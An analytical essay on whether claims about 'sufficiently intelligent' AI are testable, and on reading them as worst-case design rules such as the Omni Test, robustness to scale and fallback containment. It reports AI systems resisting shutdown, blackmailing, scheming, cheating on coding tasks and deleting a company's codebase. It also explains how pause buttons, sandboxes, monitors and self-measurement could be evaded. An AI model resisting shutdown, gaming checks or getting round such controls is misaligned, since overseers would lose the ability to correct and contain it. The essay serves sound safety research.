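# Claims about "sufficiently intelligent" AI read as worst-case design rules instead of predictions

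## What "sufficiently intelligent" claims say and why critics call them untestable

AI safety is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does no serious harm, including systems more capable than any that exist yet. Writers in the field can't experiment on systems that haven't been built, so they have often reasoned from general premises about goals and intelligence to conclusions of the form "a sufficiently intelligent agent would do X", where an agent is any system that picks its actions to reach a goal. For example, "a sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being switched off" or "would find a way around any barrier its designers thought of". These are *threshold claims*, meaning claims that an agent above some unspecified level of capability would behave in a certain way or could do a certain thing.

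Critics object that nobody could test such a claim, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not intelligent enough. Some defenders answer that the claims are advice to designers about what to stop relying on, not forecasts. Judging that answer requires first knowing what is wrong with the claims as forecasts and how serious the problem is.

Real threshold claims are easy to find. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would by default have incentives to pursue certain useful subgoals, such as getting more computing power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares restate the argument sympathetically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* but call it "primarily philosophical". Avoiding shutdown, as in the off-switch example, is another such subgoal, since a system that is off can rarely pursue its goal.

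*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article from Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, also includes a caveat that could excuse a counterexample. The article concerns agents whose preferences run in circles. Such an agent pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley, and ends up where it began, $150 poorer. Strong enough optimization should remove such waste, so humans should not be able to predict that a highly optimized agent will make this kind of mistake. But the article allows that a powerful agent "might not be sufficiently optimized", and a defender could use this caveat to explain away a powerful system that did ride in circles. The caveat does have some independent content, since it describes a system that runs fixed algorithms on enormous computing power and cannot modify itself.

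### The missing number

Written out in full, the off-switch claim is that there is a level of capability c such that every agent at or above c resists shutdown. In symbols, with B(x) for "agent x does B":

∃c ∀x (capability(x) ≥ c → B(x))

The trouble is that nobody states c. Suppose testers examine a system of capability k and it lets them switch it off.

1. If the claim is true, every agent at or above c resists.
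2. This agent did not resist.
3. So this agent is below c, which means that c is greater than k.

Whether the testers find one docile system or a thousand, they learn only that the threshold c, if it exists, lies above the most capable system they tested. They still have no evidence about whether it exists.

The formula can also be trivially true. If capability has a ceiling and c is set above it, no agent ever reaches c, so "every agent that reaches c resists" holds automatically. A serious version of the claim must therefore add that agents above c are possible. One docile agent at the ceiling of possible intelligence would then refute the claim, but nobody can test such an agent.

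Supporting cases don't prove the claim either. If a system of capability k resists shutdown, it may do so for reasons unrelated to its intelligence, and a more capable system might still comply. Any finite list of systems that resist also leaves out systems nobody has examined.

The opposite claim also fits the same record. "A sufficiently intelligent agent would see that it ought to accept shutdown" has the same form, and its defenders can dismiss every agent that resists as not yet intelligent enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes two rival hypotheses, "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many swans are black". After an ornithologist has counted 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group may be the exceptions, and that remains so however many more swans are counted. Likewise, every AI system built so far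 could be one of the exceptions.

### Falsifiability and mixed statements

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation could contradict it. The idea is Karl Popper's, and he used it to separate science from everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he started from the asymmetry that no number of cases can verify a universal law, but a single genuine counterexample contradicts it. The contradicting statement has the form "there is an X at Y". For example, a working perpetual motion machine at a particular place and time would contradict the conservation of energy.

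Popper separated this logic from scientific practice. Instruments fail and observers make mistakes, so scientists may reasonably keep a theory after one result contradicts it. It is therefore normal for a defender of a threshold claim to doubt a single test. Threshold claims are unusual because even a result that everyone accepts and many laboratories have repeated does not contradict them.

In his 1957 paper *Between Analytic and Empirical*, the philosopher John Watkins described statements that are immune to refutation in this way. He called them "all-and-some" statements because they have the form "for every … there is some …". One of his examples is "every substance is soluble in some solvent". Dissolving a substance confirms the statement in a weak sense, but failing to dissolve it doesn't refute the statement, because a solvent nobody has tried might still work.

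A threshold claim reverses the quantifiers of an all-and-some statement. It has the form "there is some level such that every agent at or above it resists", and its negation is the all-and-some statement "for every level there is some agent at or above it that does not resist". Watkins covered this case too. Falsifying the threshold claim would require verifying its negation, and verifying the claim would require falsifying its negation. Nobody can verify or falsify an all-and-some statement of this kind, so the threshold claim is also unfalsifiable and unverifiable.

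The example about barriers is even harder to test because it contains its own all-and-some statement, that for every barrier there is some way around it. Suppose someone did fix c, built an agent at that level and locked it in a sealed computer, and the agent failed to get out for a month. This would not show that there is no way out, just as a month of failed experiments would not show that gold has no solvent. To be testable, the claim needs a time limit as well as a level.

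Watkins compared doctrines of this type to the statement that a house is haunted. Hearing rustling at night confirms the statement a little, but seeing nothing doesn't refute it, since ghosts are often invisible. He added that believers may treat a very few instances as a triumphant vindication. Threshold claims make it easy to treat evidence in the same uneven way. A believer can take one model that resists shutdown in a laboratory as a sign of how future systems will behave, and dismiss a million that comply as too weak to count as evidence.

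However, a statement's form alone does not determine whether it can be tested. The economist Philippe Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, took a counterexample from Herbert Simon: "there is a number k such that in every observation, y equals k times x". This is also a "there is … for all" statement with an unstated number, but two observations can refute it. If x is 1 and y is 2 in the first, k must be 2. If x is 2 and y is 6 in the second, k must be 3, so no single k fits both. This is possible because each observation gives an exact value for k. By contrast, a docile agent only raises the minimum possible value of c, and no observation sets a maximum, so observations can never contradict each other.

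### When "sufficiently" becomes circular

The weakest way to defend a threshold claim is to define "sufficiently intelligent" as "intelligent enough to do X", which makes the claim true by definition and uninformative about any machine. *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) comes close to this by defining a sufficiently advanced AI as one smart enough that people need to start thinking about whatever difficulty is under discussion. Taken alone, that definition guarantees that every sufficiently advanced AI poses the difficulty.

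But Yudkowsky also gives a criterion that does not mention resistance. He says people probably need not worry about an AI fighting its off-switch until it knows that it has one and that pressing it would keep the AI from achieving its other goals. A tester can check for this knowledge separately from the behavior, which removes the circularity. The criterion does not supply c, though, because it gives a lower bound on the threshold and the claim needs an upper bound. Yudkowsky treats this knowledge as necessary for the problem to arise, so an AI that has it and still accepts shutdown does not contradict him. An AI that fought the switch without it would be surprising on his account.

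A threshold claim has content about the world if its "sufficiently" is not circular, though that content is hard to test. Watkins rejected the suspicion that all-and-some statements are definitions in disguise, and his argument also applies to threshold claims. "Every substance has a solvent" is compatible with every observation, but it contradicts the testable hypothesis that gold is insoluble, which an empty statement could not do. Similarly, if agents above c exist, the off-switch claim contradicts the hypothesis that no AI system, however capable, resists shutdown. That hypothesis is testable because one resisting system would refute it.

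### What would make the claim testable

Watkins asked why "everybody has a mother" is a respectable hypothesis and "everybody has a soul-mate" is a myth, when both are all-and-some statements, claiming that for every person there is some other person of a certain kind. If a mother is defined as the woman a person was once connected to by an umbilical cord, investigators know where to look for anyone's mother, and a person who developed in a test tube without that connection would refute the hypothesis. Nobody can say where to look for a soul-mate. There are several ways to make a threshold claim testable by saying where to look for the threshold.

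One is to fix c. "Every agent that scores above 90 percent on this test of planning will try to prevent its own shutdown" is falsifiable, because a single high scorer that doesn't try would refute it. (The "capability thresholds" in AI companies' safety policies are specified test levels of this sort, set to trigger precautions, unlike the unspecified threshold here.) A softer version puts c somewhere within a range that testers can reach. Watkins illustrated this with a search for a mermaid. If she lives in a region that someone can search completely, the search is certain to find her. If the searcher can cover only a random tenth of the region, the chance is one in ten, and if the region has no boundary, the searcher has no basis for expecting to find her.

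Adding a date can also make such a claim testable. Watkins imagined a researcher looking for a cure for a disease. No failed search can refute "a cure exists", but "three years of hard research will find a cure" can turn out to be false. A comparable claim about AI would be that by the end of some stated year, at least one developer will have a system that resists shutdown in an agreed test. The predicted event must be observable, so "by 2030 there will be an agent above the threshold" is hardly more testable than the undated claim if nobody can recognize the threshold.

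The last option is to predict a trend below c, with resistance becoming more common or more skillful as systems improve, long before it becomes universal. Testers could compare weak and strong systems under the same conditions, and the prediction would lose support if resistance stayed flat or fell as capability rose. This test doesn't require a superintelligence or an exact value for c, but it assumes that resistance develops gradually. If resistance appeared all at once at c, tests below c would show no trend.

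Physicists routinely make this kind of repair. Carl Hempel, whose views Watkins had attacked, answered that science does use unrestricted all-and-some statements, such as the hypothesis that every elementary particle has an anti-particle. Watkins's *A Rejoinder to Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958) points out that physicists had combined this hypothesis with the description of an experiment to predict that certain events would occur in an accelerator at Berkeley about once an hour.

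Each more specific version of the claim adds something to the original, so refuting that version does not refute the original. If compliant agents refute a threshold at level 7, the claimant can move the threshold to level 8. Popper's answer was that the parties must agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation.

### The charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

The best-known recent statement of the objection is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labor with AI. The essay begins by noting that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the matter. It criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for halting the development of superintelligence. The book's thesis, as the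 essay summarizes it, is that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences alien to ours and, once they are more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Yudkowsky and Soares's case includes a pure threshold claim about ability, that past a certain point an AI must never try to kill us, "because it would succeed".

Barnett and colleagues ask that predictions about an unfriendly superintelligence follow from a theory that has support elsewhere. They grant that it would be unreasonable to insist on direct evidence from a superintelligence that already exists. But they call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it yields predictions only about future superintelligence and no testable ones about earlier systems. In the terms used above, they are asking for a trend below c.

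Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from earlier systems that they say fits the predictions of a theory of alien drives. Their online appendix includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are rare and recognizably human, and that a theory of human drives explains them better. They add that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

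That last point is hard to reconcile with the essay's title. If friendly behavior counts against the theory, then the theory makes predictions about present systems that turned out wrong, so it can't be compatible with every observation. Popper's examples suggest how to combine the two complaints. He thought psychoanalysis had been compatible with all possible behavior from the start, while Marxism had once made real predictions and became irrefutable only when its followers revised it after those predictions failed. Barnett and colleagues leave open which happened here. They write that either Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their past claims or the claims were always vague enough to fit anything. Only reading the old texts could show which accusation is right.

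Yudkowsky and Soares discount a model's friendly behavior because companies train their models to sound friendly, so a model would sound friendly whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues answer with the analogy of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people trust the coworker from long experience with coworkers, and whether anyone has comparable grounds for trusting a new kind of mind is the point in dispute. Still, anyone who says good behavior is uninformative because training produces it should be able to name some behavior that training would not produce and that would change their mind.

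It seems reasonable to demand predictions about earlier systems if the demand is limited to predictions that the theory itself implies. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, though not what color it is. Defenders sometimes answer that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. A chemist may know where a reaction will settle without knowing the intermediate stages, and a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing any of its moves. Both examples are true, but the confidence in each comes from a great many earlier reactions or games.

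Whether weaker AI systems will provide evidence about these claims is partly an empirical question. Barnett and colleagues think they will, because they see a long continuum between powerless agents and agents that could take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, since it is hard to shut off but could not take over the world. If AI systems pass through that middle range slowly, people will be able to observe the evidence before any system reaches the "sufficiently intelligent" threshold.

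### Untestable does not mean false

Even if critics are right that some threshold claim is compatible with everything anyone will observe in time, the claim may still be true. Imagine people who have spent their whole lives in an underground bunker. They see things fall to the floor, and "things fall down" accounts for everything they see. The idea that every mass attracts every other would seem to them more complicated and no better supported, even though it is true.

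If a threshold claim is unfalsifiable, so is its denial, as Watkins showed for mixed statements generally. Unfalsifiability is therefore no reason to prefer one over the other. Critics who conclude that intelligent agents will be no trouble because nobody can test the claim have taken a side without evidence, as their opponents may have too.

Scientists don't always follow Popper's criterion either. The philosopher John Norton (2025), in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, cites the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is roughly uniform at a *sufficiently* large scale. Irregularities persist at the largest scales that astronomers can probe, and in an infinite universe a defender can always move to a larger one, which is the same move as raising c. Cosmologists build on the principle anyway. The claim that atoms exist was also unfalsifiable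 for most of its history, because its proponents held that atoms were far too small to detect. Dowsing is falsifiable, and a German ministry funded a test of 500 dowsers in 1986, but its falsifiability doesn't make it more credible. Norton judges a claim by how strongly the evidence supports it, though he allows that unfalsifiability can be a symptom of weak evidence or of a defender dodging a refutation.

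This supports threshold claims less than their defenders might hope. The cosmological principle is part of a theory that has succeeded in many other ways, and scientists accepted atoms once they had evidence for them. The people in the bunker could also get evidence, by measuring the attraction between lead balls indoors with a torsion balance, as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s. Until someone does, the possibility that the hypothesis is true is a reason to keep considering it, but not to be confident in it.

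## The reply that safety should not rest on guesses about an AI's limits

People who build AI systems have to choose designs before evidence of that kind exists. Some defenders of threshold claims say the claims are meant for this situation. They read "a sufficiently intelligent agent would find a way around any barrier" as a *design rule* that designers should not build a system that is safe only because of the barrier. A designer can follow this rule without believing that such an agent will be built.

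An early version of this reply appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He ruled out solutions that rely "on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information" because they might work well for a while but would fail utterly in the long term. That reason is a prediction, so he had not yet separated the design rule from the forecast. He did so a few pages later, using the example of a toll bridge.

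### Two conservative numbers for one bridge

A company that builds a toll bridge needs two cautious estimates of traffic, a low one for revenue and a high one for the structure. Even if the accountant and the engineer both expect 10,000 vehicles a day, the accountant budgets for 5,000 and the engineer builds for 100,000, most of them fifteen-ton trucks.

Yudkowsky thought people were using an accountant's caution where they needed an engineer's. A forecaster who is cautious in the accountant's sense assumes that an AI will improve slowly, over months or years, and will need human help. Yudkowsky wanted designers to plan for an AI that improves by itself in weeks or hours.

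The difference is easy to write down. Let C be the capability that a system will turn out to have. A forecast is a statement about C, for example that it will very probably reach some high level c:

P(C ≥ c) > 0.9

Now let d be a design, and let L(d, c) be the loss, meaning the harm done if people run design d and the system has capability c. The design rule is:

choose d so that L(d, c) ≤ a for every c in R

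Here a is the largest loss anyone is willing to accept, and R is the *worst-case range*, the set of capability levels that the design has to withstand. The rule contains neither a probability nor C.

Suppose there are three levels of capability and the acceptable loss is 10. Design 1 does no harm at the low and middle levels and 1,000 units of harm at the high one. Design 2 does 5 units at every level. An engineer who gives the high level a 1 percent chance expects 10 units of harm from design 1 and prefers design 2. A colleague who puts the chance at 0.1 percent expects 1 unit and prefers design 1. If R includes all three levels, both engineers choose design 2 under the rule, and so does a third who has no opinion about the odds. But if R stops at the middle level, both designs pass. Much of the disagreement about the forecast can therefore become a disagreement about which levels R should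 include.

Reading the claim as an instruction does deal with the complaint about docile systems, at least on the surface. An instruction is neither true nor false, so a system that lets testers switch it off is not a counterexample. But the instruction can still be bad advice, and applying it requires values of L(d, c) for levels of capability that nobody has built. Choosing those values takes beliefs about how such systems would behave.

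People do adopt worst-case design rules without predicting the worst case. *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, a blog post on AI safety, grants that most wild dreams in the history of AI have not come true. It still recommends designing for the most awkward possibility, because the damage would be unacceptable even if it is unlikely. Similarly, according to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), researchers who work on one family of training methods assume that they will have no tools for reading a model's internal workings, although they expect to have some. They make this assumption because they want a method that works without the tools, and such a method should also work with them.

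Listeners still tend to hear this reply as a forecast. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines from 2017, says that "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities." In *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) asked researchers about this principle. The computer scientist Dan Weld agreed with it at once, since as a scientist he was against unjustified assumptions of any kind, but it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was more worried about job losses and terrorists. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, said that people working on safety should assume AI "will become maximally capable". That goes further than the principle, because it adds the premise that AI has no limit to the safety argument instead of only removing the premise that it has one.

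### The Omni Test and the planets

The strictest form of the rule sets no upper limit on R. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, calls it the *Omni Test*. Under this test, an AI that suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it should still act as its designers intended, or at least avoid catastrophe or fail safely. If it would do something destructive, the designers should treat that as a bug now, however weak the current system is.

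The test supposes that the AI is omnipotent. No machine could be, so nobody can mistake the test for a prediction. It is used to find *limit assumptions*, which are a safety argument's premises that the system can't know, do or gain something, or can't do it fast enough. Omnipotence would make all of these premises false at once, so the designer can see whether the argument still holds without them. If it doesn't, at least one of them was a *load-bearing premise*, meaning one that the whole argument fails without.

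Passing the test is somewhat easier than its name suggests, because failing safely counts as passing. Arbital concedes that perhaps no design could use sudden unlimited power well, but a program can still notice that something very strange has happened, save its state to disk and stop.

One reason to care about a situation thought to be impossible is that people have no reliable way to set an upper limit on what an advanced agent could do, or a lower limit on how long it would take. Yudkowsky also counts an AI's search for a way past a security measure as a design error, even when everyone expects the search to find nothing. The programmers chose what the computer would do, and they could have chosen something else.

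The third part is an example from spaceflight. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, NASA engineers find that a space probe's operating system will crash if seven planets line up. They fix the bug because the operating system should never crash and they control the code, even though they could argue that the planets won't line up during the probe's lifetime. The article on the Omni Test has a similar story in which a rocket's engines will explode if four planets line up, which nobody expects for a hundred years.

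Astronomers can calculate the positions of the planets centuries ahead, so the engineers in the story know the crash won't come, yet they fix the code anyway. Their reason must be that a crash under one odd condition shows a more general flaw in the code, not that they are uncertain about limits. That is a separate premise and needs its own evidence. AI designers have no comparable way to calculate future capabilities, so the uncertainty argument applies with more force to AI than to the planets. It would still apply if the premise about general flaws turned out to be wrong.

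Yudkowsky recommends this standard for space probes, the control rods of nuclear reactors and advanced AI, where a failure would be catastrophic and impossible to fix afterward. He doesn't recommend it for all software. According to Arbital, the makers of a word processor may reasonably wait until a customer complains.

### Robustness to scale

Many alignment researchers have adopted the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's terms for this idea. In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), he calls a design robust to scale if it keeps working, or at least fails gracefully, when its capabilities change, and he distinguishes three kinds of robustness.

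The Omni Test checks for *robustness to scaling up*, which means that the design must not depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Garrabrant checks this by asking what would happen if whatever the AI is optimizing for were actually maximized. Suppose designers give an AI a goal and add restrictions so that the best way to reach the goal has a side effect they like. A stronger version of the AI may find a way around the restrictions and reach the goal without the side effect.

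*Robustness to scaling down* means that the design doesn't depend on the system being strong enough. His example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. It behaves well if its predictions are perfect. If they are poor, the errors multiply, particularly when the design uses many predicted people whose judgments build on one another, and the system may end up pursuing something close to a random goal.

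*Robustness to relative scale* concerns the parts of a system. If one part proposes plans and another looks for faults in them, a proposer that outgrows the checker may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital, doubted that large gaps of this sort would open up unnoticed.)

Scaling down matters to the formal rule because L(d, c) need not rise with c. Garrabrant's predictor, for example, is safe at the highest capability but dangerous at lower levels. It is a counterexample to what Yudkowsky's bridge analogy suggests, which is that a design safe at high capability is probably safe at low capability too, just as a minivan can cross a bridge built for tanks. A team that took Yampolskiy's advice literally and checked only the maximum would approve the predictor. The formal rule applies "for every c in R", so the team must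 also check the weak and middling levels.

### How strict the rule can be

Writers endorse three versions of the rule, which differ in strength, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

The strictest is safety at any capability, which is the Omni Test.

A weaker version requires safety only across a bounded range. R then has a stated upper end, perhaps well above anything the developers expect to build, and they promise nothing beyond it. This version supplies the number that threshold claims lack. If a developer says "this design is safe up to capability 8", other people can test the design at 6 or 7. If a later system turns out to be a 9, the developer has to make a new safety argument for it. This version fits Garrabrant's advice to be careful not to push designs too far when they are not very robust.

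The weakest version of this reply lets a design's safety depend on an assumption about the AI's limits, as long as the designers admit it. Garrabrant writes that robustness to scale is very difficult and that people may decide to build an AI without it, but "we should at least realize that we are doing that." Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* recommends similar openness in arguments. If a critic says that a scheme will fail because of X, and its author answers that X will be fine because of Y and Z, the author should mark Y and Z as important claims that may need their own debate. The article also warns that listing a scheme's premises makes it look less likely to work, even though the prediction that it will fail depends on premises too.

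Flagging an assumption properly requires stating it in specific terms. In Yudkowsky's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a security expert named Coral tells a philanthropist named Amber to write down why a system is safe, using neutral facts. Amber tries "the password has high-enough entropy" (roughly, enough randomness to make it hard to guess). Coral objects that "enough" describes what Amber wants rather than the password. She also rejects "sufficient" and asks for figures, such as how many guesses an attacker can make. This is a good standard, and "sufficiently intelligent" also fails it because it doesn't specify how intelligent the AI is.

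The first two strengths are conditions on the design, and any design that meets the first also meets the second. The third is a condition on what the designers write, so they can satisfy it without changing any code. It still has some value, because a team that has written down an assumption can watch for signs that it is becoming false.

### Ten minutes to press pause

Arbital and MIRI both illustrate how to follow the rule with the same case, an AI that improves itself as it runs. Under design A, an operator watches a display of the AI's abilities and presses a pause button if they jump. The operator needs ten minutes to notice the jump, decide what to do and press the button. Under design B, the system measures its own improvement and, when the improvement passes a limit X, suspends itself until a programmer has checked what changed.

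"The operator will react in time" is the sort of statement Coral would send back. In neutral terms, design A rests on at least these assumptions:

1. An operator is at the display at all hours.
2. The operator never takes more than ten minutes.
3. No jump in ability leads to serious harm in less than ten minutes.

The developer can arrange the first two, which are about staffing, but nobody can arrange the third, which is an assumption about the AI's limits. The record might look reassuring, because if no sharp gain has ever happened within a single day (1,440 minutes), the operator seems to have 144 times as long as necessary.

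Yudkowsky once heard this kind of argument from someone who thought an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was unlikely to gain power so fast. According to the dialogue, he replied, "It shouldn't be your job to guess how fast the AGI might improve!" He added that if the code hurts people at some speeds of improvement, it is the wrong code, whatever the true speed turns out to be.

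Design B removes the third assumption only if the system checks any new ability before using it. If it checked once a minute, B would still rest on a guess about speed, with one minute in place of ten. MIRI describes a system that waits for an operator to approve a new capability before using it, so the design no longer depends on somebody being present and quick enough to object. The system must also measure its improvement from the last approved version. If X is 5 percent and the system compares each step only with the step before, fifteen steps of 4 percent will all pass, and together they make it 80 percent better.

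B still assumes that the measurement stays reliable, that gains smaller than X are harmless, and that the programmer who checks the changes will notice if something is wrong. Yudkowsky concedes that some other mistake may keep the system from working as intended, but he calls that "a better problem to worry about" than a system that hurts people even when it does work as intended.

He has a good case against A. If a dangerous gain takes five minutes, A can fail even when the operator is alert and the button works perfectly. B fails only when part of it is faulty. Engineers can look for those faults today by giving the system improvements of known size and checking whether the measurement detects them, whereas nobody can yet find out how fast a future system will improve.

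The measurement could still depend on an assumption about the AI's limits, though. If a more capable system could falsify the readings, B is safe only while the AI lacks that ability or has no reason to use it. Tests on weak systems can't rule this problem out, because engineers can test only with improvements they already know how to make. Success on every system so far is weak evidence that the measurement will work on much stronger ones. So B passes the Omni Test only if the AI's goals are such that it would not tamper with the measurement even if it could.

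Counting assumptions is also a poor way to choose between designs. Design A has one assumption that worries people, and design B arguably has three. Coral remarks that it is better to use two true assumptions than one false one. B is preferable because its assumptions are more within the designers' control, though this preference would weaken if measuring an AI's abilities turned out to be harder than estimating how fast those abilities grow.

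### First and fallback defenses

A developer who builds B can still keep the operator and the pause button. Yudkowsky objects only to relying on such measures. According to Arbital, a designer should first assume that every measure for thwarting a hostile AI will fail, and design an AI that stays harmless, or fails safely, whatever it learns or becomes able to do. The designer should then assume that this design has failed, and add whatever measures might still prevent a total catastrophe.

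In the second step, designers may assume that the AI has a realistic amount of power and can't break the laws of physics as people understand them. Estimating its actual abilities is also reasonable at this stage. For example, designers first try to build an AI that doesn't want unapproved communication channels. Then they put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and make sure no cellphone towers are nearby.

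Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares the cage to the concrete containment shell of a nuclear power plant. The shell is there in case the core melts down, but no operator relies on it to make a planned meltdown safe. Similarly, if an AI tried to get out and the cage stopped it, its operators should be alarmed and look for the assumption that had failed.

The order changes what designers work on first. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky wants designers of an off-switch to start with how to build an agent that doesn't mind the switch being pressed, rather than with the more obvious question of how to guard it.

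Another reason not to rely on a fallback is that it may fail at the same time as the first defense. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. But a fallback that relies on the AI's weakness is most likely to fail when the AI has become unexpectedly strong, which may also be what broke the first defense. In the worst case, the two always fail together, so the chance of both failing is one in ten and the fallback adds no protection.

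### Which measures pass

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* roughly sorts safety measures into three kinds, using the example of an AI that suddenly gets access to the Internet. A *directed* AI uses the access to do good, because it wants good outcomes and understands which actions lead to them. A *limited* AI does nothing with it, because its programmers haven't yet approved acting on the Internet. *Opposition* means keeping the AI off the Internet by force, in case it would do harm there. Opposition always relies on an assumption about what the AI can't do, but direction and limitation don't have to if they work.

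The table sorts some common measures in more detail. Its last column gives the premise designers would have to write down to satisfy the weakest version of the rule.

| Measure | Safe at any capability? | Safe across a bounded range? | Premise to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with a pause button | No | Yes, if every gain in the range is slower than the operator | How fast gains can come |
| Sandbox, airgap or Faraday cage | No | Yes, below the level at which the system finds a way out | No overlooked way out exists within the system's reach |
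| Removing dangerous knowledge | No | Yes, while the system can't work it out again or look it up | The knowledge stays gone |
| List of forbidden plans | No | Yes, while people can foresee every harmful plan within reach | The list is complete |
| Using a less capable model | No | Yes, if the range covers all that the model can do with added tools or training | Tests reveal its full ability |
| Second AI that checks the first | No, if only the first one improves | Yes, while the checker keeps up | The size of the gap between them |
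| List of approved plans | Yes, if the approved plans are harmless in any hands | Yes, on a weaker form of the same condition | The system doesn't stretch the approvals |
| Self-suspension after unapproved gains | Yes, if no system would or could defeat the measurement | Yes, where the measurement is reliable | The measurement is accurate |
| AI that wants good outcomes | Yes, if its goals are right | Perhaps not at the low end, where it may misjudge what is good | Its goals are right and stay so |

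The "no" entries follow from the descriptions of the measures, not from experiments, because under the Omni Test the AI is assumed to have exactly the ability that each of these measures relies on it lacking. The "yes" entries are all conditional, and the hard research is in meeting those conditions.

Much of what developers can do now belongs in the upper part of the table. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes many tools for limiting a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence. They include sandboxing, which restricts how an AI agent can affect the world directly, "unlearning", which suppresses harmful capabilities, and using less intelligent systems for tasks that don't need the best ones. One of its examples is an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Keeping an agent away from the only copy of the code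 would prevent that sort of accident, so the restriction is well worth having even if it fails the Omni Test because a superintelligence might get around it.

Developers have also begun to write their assumptions about an AI's limits into *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds, the first of which is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. That argument can be sound for a weak model, but it no longer holds as models improve.

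*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers sample wording for such arguments. One sample argument is that a system could cause serious harm, but controls stop it from using those capabilities, nobody will modify it to get around them, and nobody will steal the model. This is the kind of flagging Garrabrant asks for, and it satisfies the weakest version of the rule. A second is that a system can't cause serious harm however people modify or use it, based partly on training that makes it refuse dangerous requests "across tested scenarios". But a system's refusals don't show what it is able to do, and a limited set of tested scenarios can't cover every way people might modify or use it.

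The lower part of the table is much harder to build. Arbital uses the off-switch to show why. If programmers add a wish for the switch to exist, the AI will want it to exist and never be pressed. If they make the AI want the switch pressed whenever people want that, it will prefer that people never want it. If they make the AI want to shut down once someone has pressed the switch, it may first build a second agent to finish the job. They could try to stop the AI from thinking about the switch, but an accurate picture of its surroundings includes the switch. The article calls how to carry out its principle a major open problem.

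There may be no design d that keeps the loss acceptable at every level in R, or none that anyone knows how to build. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that engineers can always make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. He advised them not to give up too soon, though, because designing for the worst may be less demanding than they expect.

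## What computer security lends to the rule and what it does not

Yudkowsky took much of this way of thinking from computer security, where designers routinely plan for attackers they have no evidence of. Following the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, he calls it the *security mindset*, the habit of asking how a system could fail and removing assumptions from the argument that it is safe. If security engineers can follow worst-case rules without forecasting anything, perhaps AI designers can too.

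The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Buck Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, imagines someone objecting that this is too pessimistic because usually nobody is listening. A cryptographer can agree and still assume an eavesdropper, since a method that works against someone who reads everything also works against someone who reads less. If no such method exists, the cryptographer learns that people must keep eavesdroppers away from the messages. Both results are useful even if eavesdroppers are rare.

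Passwords show how a designer can remove an assumption. A computer that keeps everyone's password in a file is safe only if no attacker can read the file. In Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI, Amber suggests encrypting it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must also store the key, and an attacker may find that too. Hiding seven keys in seven places is hardly better, because a trick that exposes the first two will probably expose the rest.

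Coral's solution is to store no passwords. When a user chooses a password, the computer puts it through a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and keeps only the result. At each login it hashes what the user types and compares the two results. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing in a hash doesn't open an account, so the designer no longer needs to argue about whether anyone can read the file.

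The design still assumes that the hash function is hard to reverse and the password hard to guess, since a thief can hash a list of common passwords and look for matches. Designers make this harder by "salting" the hash. The computer adds a random string such as "Q4bL" to the password "rainbow" and hashes "Q4bLrainbow", whose hash won't appear in any table the thief prepared in advance. Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash function has a flaw.

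Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, is an older rule of the same kind. It requires a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A designer can follow it without predicting that the enemy will steal the plans, but still assumes that the enemy doesn't have the key.

### Attackers with a time limit

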